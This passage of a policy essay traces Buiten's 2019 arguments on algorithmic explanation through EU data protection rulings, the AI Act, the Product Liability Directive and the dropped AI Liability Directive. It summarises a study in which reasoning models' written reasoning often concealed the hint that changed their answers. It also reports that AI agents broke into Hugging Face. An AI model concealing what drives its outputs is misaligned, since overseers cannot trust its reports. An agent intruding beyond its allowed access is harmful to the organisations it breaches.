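Lost accuracy is a reason not to require explanations only if explainable models are less accurate. Buiten says there "may be" a trade-off, because linear models are easy to interpret but capture only simple relationships. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed this the following month in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that when the data consist of meaningful variables, interpretable models often do about as well as complex ones. She also argued that any explanation added to a black box afterwards must be partly wrong, because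 a perfectly faithful one would be equivalent to the model itself. *Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the trade-off as contentious.

Recent experiments suggest that interpretable models perform slightly worse than black boxes. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box had an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each variable. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. If the models were predicting loan defaults, the black box would correctly rank about 17 more of every 1,000 pairs of one borrower who defaults and one who repays. An interpretable neural network in *XNNTab* (2025) matched the black boxes on some data sets and fell slightly behind the best of them on others.

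Developers may instead face longer training times. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets and found that the models designed to have the sparsest structure took significantly longer to train. All three studies used tabular data, the kind that lenders and employers hold. Lost accuracy therefore looks like a weak reason to refuse an explanation for the loan, job and parole decisions that Buiten mentions. The results reveal little about systems that work with images or free text.

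The study with the 0.917 black box also counts against Rudin's remedy. Its researchers found that general-purpose explanation tools recovered most of what the interpretable model would have shown. But the obvious way of reading the output of LIME, a tool that fits a simple model around a single prediction, reversed the direction of every effect. A borrower who received a reversed explanation might try to fix the wrong thing. The researchers caught the mistake during development and wrote an automatic test to prevent it.

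### Asking an algorithm to explain itself

Buiten wants the law to settle in advance which factors an explanation must cover, because a court can ask a human witness to clarify an answer but can't get a refined explanation from an algorithm without additional training data. That claim was too strong even in 2019. If the producer has kept the model and the inputs, an expert can vary the inputs and rerun the model years later, which is the kind of testing Buiten herself recommends. The greater obstacle is that a system may have kept learning since it made the decision, so the version that made it may no longer exist. A law could require producers to keep a copy of that version.

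Language models weaken the claim further, since anyone can ask one a follow-up question and get a fluent answer, which may not be true. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested something close to this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed a model's choice, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. In the other cases, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned what had changed the answer.

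Newer models have replaced both, and the experiment tested reasoning written before an answer, not replies to later questions. Still, a court would be unwise to rely on a model's own account without checking it. The researchers' method of changing one input and comparing the results is a good way to check.

### What EU law now requires

Buiten found some provisions of the GDPR too vague, including the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union has since explained what this right means, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that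 her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought the agency should disclose more, including its mathematical formula and the value it had assigned to her for each factor.

The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. She had to be able to understand which of her data the agency had used, so that she could contest the decision. The judges added that the Vienna court could decide it was enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

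The ruling is very close to Buiten's position on usefulness but stricter on feasibility, because the Court held that complexity does not relieve a company of its duty to explain. The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company that cannot explain its model therefore seems unable to use it lawfully for such decisions, which comes close to turning Buiten's fallback into a rule. But the form of explanation the Court suggested would not help the applicant from group B much. The applicant would learn that a northern address would have changed the result, but would not learn the acceptance rates.

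Buiten lists trade secrets as a possible justification for opacity. Austrian law went further and, as a rule, denied people access to their data if this would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and may allow full or partial disclosure. Buiten doesn't consider this kind of procedure. It seems better than having a legislature weigh secrecy in general terms, because the authority or court can see what the secret is.

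The AI Act requires different information for different recipients. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must state its accuracy and foreseeable risks. They must also cover its performance for particular groups and the data behind the system "when appropriate", and its technical ability to explain its output "where applicable". The Act therefore allows systems that lack this ability. An employer that buys a recruitment tool would receive this information, but Article 13 does not require that a rejected candidate receive any of it.

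The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out the candidate's own right to an explanation. It applies to most of the high-risk uses in Annex III, when a deployer bases a decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right in the Austrian case, this right also covers decisions that are not solely automated. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The Act doesn't define "main elements", which could mean the main factors, a counterfactual or something vaguer. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable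 people to challenge the decision effectively, which is also how the Court read the GDPR.

It is unclear when the Article 86 right to an explanation begins. The amended Article 113, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, makes the Act generally applicable from 2 August 2026 but defers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 13 is deferred, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally, the Act already gives people the right. However, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes, the deferred sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A deployer could argue that no Annex III system legally counts as high-risk until those rules apply in December 2027, and that the deployer owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 before then.

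## How did these ideas fare in EU debates on liability and AI law?

The clearest link between Buiten's article and EU policy is her own later work, which is mostly about who should pay when AI causes harm. In March 2021, a month before the Commission proposed the AI Act, the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, published *EU liability rules for the age of artificial intelligence* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2021), which recommended changes to those rules. Two CERRE members, Vodafone and Google, supported the project but were not responsible for its contents. Representatives of BEUC and of the Commission's departments for justice, digital policy and the internal market took part in discussions. Google has an obvious interest in how liability law treats software, but the recommendations do not consistently favour it. They would make software producers easier to sue,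 though they stop well short of strict liability for all AI.

### From explanations to incentives

In 2019, Buiten asked what a court would need to know about an algorithm to decide a claim. Two years later, she and her co-authors assumed that courts would often have to decide without that knowledge. They kept her distinction between disclosing inputs, the decision process and outcomes, and her question about who would use the information. But since a useful explanation isn't always feasible, they concluded that liability rules must also work for systems nobody can explain. They were also less worried about judges' lack of expertise, because patients don't understand how their medicines work either, and courts rely on expert witnesses in such cases.

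Buiten and her colleagues took an economic approach to liability, treating it as a way to give people a reason to prevent harm. In their view, it should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. With an ordinary car, that is often the driver. In a self-driving car, the manufacturer's software makes the decisions, so Buiten and her colleagues would shift more of the liability to producers. They would still hold operators (the owners or users of a system) responsible for what they control, because operators choose where to use the system, keep it updated and benefit from it.

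A numerical example in the report shows how the choice between negligence and strict liability affects what a court needs to know. A system has a 5% chance of a failure that would do €1 million of harm to other people, and a firm taking the right amount of care would have reduced the chance to 1%. In an idealised version of negligence, the firm pays only for the excess risk:

damages = (p − q)/p × X

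Here p is the actual chance of failure, q is the chance that would remain with proper care, and X is the harm. If the system fails, the firm pays four-fifths of the harm, or €800,000. Under strict liability it pays the full €1 million.

The firm's expected liability is therefore €40,000 under negligence (5% of €800,000) and €50,000 under strict liability. If it cuts the risk to 1%, those amounts fall to zero and €10,000. The firm saves €40,000 under either rule, so both give it the same incentive to be careful. But a court has to work out these probabilities only under negligence. A stricter liability rule can therefore partly replace an explanation, which is the main connection with the 2019 article.

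Strict liability also has drawbacks. The firm in the example expects to pay €10,000 more, and it may decide not to offer a product whose benefits would have gone largely to others. Strict liability also works poorly when several firms must all do their part to prevent a failure and a court cannot tell which one caused it. If two suppliers split the €1 million equally, each saves only €500,000 by preventing a failure and will spend too little on safety. Firms also take too little care if some victims never sue, which can happen with opaque systems because people may not realise that an algorithm has harmed them. If only 60% of victims sue, each would have to receive about 167% of their loss for the firm to bear the full cost.

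Buiten and colleagues were open to strict liability for operators only in particular sectors or uses. They doubted that anyone could draw a clear general line between "ordinary" and "autonomous" systems, and thought that a list of high-risk technologies would also have to specify the contexts in which people use them. Buiten had raised the same objection in 2019 to using "AI" to define the scope of a law. For producers, they wanted to update the 1985 Product Liability Directive to count software as a product and make defects easier to prove. They opposed reversing the burden of proof altogether, because that would move too much risk to manufacturers.

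The team reworked the report as an academic paper, which a journal published in 2023. The discussion-paper version, *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022), again starts from the shift of control towards producers and the difficulty of foreseeing a system's errors.

### When is an AI product defective?

Under EU product liability law, a producer is liable for harm even without being at fault, but only if the product was defective. How strict the rule is therefore depends on how a defect is defined. A cancer-detection tool can give a wrong diagnosis without malfunctioning, since even a very good tool is sometimes wrong. The CERRE report suggests looking at the error rate of all systems running the same algorithm. In the terms of the 2019 article, a court would then rely on outcomes instead of tracing a single decision. The report notes a drawback raised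 by the legal scholar Gerhard Wagner, which is that every algorithm on the market except the safest might count as defective.

By 2024, Buiten was arguing that the liability standard should depend on who controls a risk and who knows about it. If one unit leaves the factory with a flaw, the buyer can do little about it, so the producer should be strictly liable. Design defects are different because users can often prevent accidents by being careful, if they understand the danger. Buiten expected most AI defects to be design defects, since every copy of a system runs the same software.

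For design defects, Buiten saw advantages in the risk-utility test that most American courts use. Under that test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk at an acceptable cost. The EU test is based on the safety the public is entitled to expect, and she doubted that the public knows what to expect of AI. A system may make fewer mistakes than a person overall and still make some that no attentive person would. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect the white side of a trailer against a bright sky. The expectations test may be too strict if people trust AI too much and too lenient if they distrust it.

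The risk-utility test brings back some of the difficulty of proof that strict liability avoids. To show that a developer should have chosen a safer design, a claimant needs to know about the data, the model and the tests, much the same information that Buiten thought in 2019 a court would need to decide negligence. She later hoped that safety standards and certification would help courts, and welcomed rules that encourage producers to disclose evidence. She also accepted that sometimes no safer design exists, and that the law might then have to prohibit the system's use, which was also her fallback in 2019.

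### What the new Product Liability Directive does

The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers software and still judges products by the safety people are entitled to expect. It does not adopt the risk-utility test, but courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 rules still cover older products.

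Suppose the clinic's program misses a tumour on a patient with dark skin, the cancer spreads, and the patient sues the developer. Under the new evidence rules in Article 9, the patient must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate, and with protection for trade secrets.

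Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the patient but eases it. The court must presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the program breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. A single missed tumour would hardly count as an obvious malfunction. But the court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the patient shows they are likely and technical complexity still makes them excessively difficult to prove. Under a recital, someone suing over an AI system need not explain how its characteristics make causation harder to prove. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

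Poor test results for dark skin would help show that a defect was likely. The patient might then win without anyone explaining why the program missed this tumour. Article 9 also allows a court to require a party to present its evidence in an easily understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. A judge doing so would apply something close to Buiten's two tests, usefulness and feasibility, to a single dispute.

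The directive does much less for people whom an algorithm has treated unfairly. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but a recital says that discrimination or purely financial loss does not by itself give rise to liability. The directive therefore offers nothing to the rejected applicant from group B or to a customer whose AI agent loses their money. ActuIA cites JPMorgan, which leaves such losses with the customer.

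### The AI Liability Directive and its withdrawal

The Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have made fault-based claims under national law easier to bring, including claims by businesses and claims over discrimination where national law allows compensation for it. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presumed a breach of the duty of care if a company refused.

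The proposal also addressed the difficulty of proving that a company's fault affected what its system did. Suppose an employer breaks a legal duty to monitor its recruitment tool, and the tool unfairly rejects an applicant. The applicant may be able to prove the breach and the loss, but not that better monitoring would have changed the result. If the breach had probably influenced the tool's output, the court could have presumed the causal link, subject to conditions that differed between high-risk and other systems, and the employer could have rebutted that presumption. The applicant would still have had to prove fault, so this was a much smaller change than strict liability.

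The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

In a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, completed in July 2025, the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini instead proposed strict liability for high-risk systems under uniform EU rules, with a single operator responsible to the victim. Having one operator to sue would help victims who cannot afford a long case against several companies, whereas making fault easier to prove does little for them.

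Bertolini's proposal requires defining "high-risk", a task the CERRE report had described as a serious obstacle. That objection is weaker now that the AI Act lists high-risk systems. But legislators drew up the list to decide which systems need safeguards in advance, and it may not suit decisions about compensation. It includes some uses that rarely cause physical injury, and systems not on it can still do serious damage.

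The argument resumed in 2026 after AI agents intruded into other organisations' computers. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that members of the European Parliament saw gaps in the law on harm caused by companies' experiments. The Product Liability Directive would not fill this gap, because it compensates only individuals and a system under test may not be on the market yet.

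In a parliamentary debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted them to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. Her reply doesn't address compensation, since the Act lets authorities fine companies but gives victims no right to damages. Without new EU rules, a company in Hugging Face's position has to rely on national law.

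### Who cites the 2019 article?

The CERRE report, which Buiten co-wrote, cites her 2019 article for the point that interpretations of autonomy-based definitions of AI vary between people and over time. It also cites the article's question about the purpose of transparency and its distinction between inputs, process and outcomes. The report agrees with the article on all these points. The citations are good evidence that Buiten took her ideas into policy advice, but not that anyone else accepted them.

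The article is not known to be cited in any official EU document, including the Commission's impact assessments for the AI Act and the AI Liability Directive and the Parliament's studies. Its influence on the legislation is therefore unproven.

The similarity between Buiten's ideas and EU law is weak evidence of influence, because many people were making the same proposals. The new Product Liability Directive covers software and eases the burden of proof, as Buiten and colleagues recommended. But the Commission's own expert group had argued in 2019 that the law should cover software however it is distributed. In 2020 the Parliament called for a review of the concepts of "product" and "defect" and of the burden of proof. Some national courts had already used disclosure orders to help claimants. The CERRE report draws on all of this. Commission officials may have found its arguments useful,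 but they could have reached the same rules without reading it. The EU did not follow Buiten on the risk-utility test.

### Was the EU too early?

Buiten ended her 2019 paper by warning against regulating before lawmakers had worked out what transparency requires in practice. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 and soon had to postpone part of it. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. The package was meant to help companies comply while keeping the Act's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the June vote approving it. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk requirements would have applied, and postponed those requirements to 2027 and 2028.

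The delay supports Buiten's warning, because it happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, and the others were still being developed. Legislators had set the compliance date before anyone had settled what compliance would involve technically. The missing standards also leave a gap in Buiten's own approach to defects, which relies on such standards to guide courts.

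More time may not fix the rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. If so, companies will face the same burdens in 2027. But Raposo's criticism is about the content of the rules, and a legislature that waited longer could have made the same choices.

The best case for acting early comes from the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which the omnibus did not postpone in the same way. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Uuk told Jahangir that about three weeks later it began asking developers about their safety practices, reportedly including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If legislators had waited to start work until AI agents broke into companies' systems, the Commission would have lacked these powers for years, since the Act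 took more than three years to pass. However, the centre-right MEP Axel Voss has criticised the enforcement as too weak.

Even this example partly supports waiting. The Commission's 2021 draft had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and the Parliament added one during the negotiations, so a law passed quickly in its original form would have lacked the rules that proved useful in 2026.

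Buiten and colleagues recommended making some rules in advance and others only after experience with the technology. Liability law suits this combination well because it can give companies a reason to prevent harm before regulators know which precautions to require. It also tends to be easier on small firms than certification, which costs about the same however few units a firm sells, whereas expected damages grow with sales. The EU has nevertheless delayed its detailed requirements for high-risk systems and dropped the proposed AI Liability Directive, which might have covered some of the harm in the meantime. A job applicant whom a recruitment tool treats unfairly in 2026 can still use existing discrimination and data protection law, but has neither the AI Act's high-risk safeguards nor the easier proof the directive would have offered.
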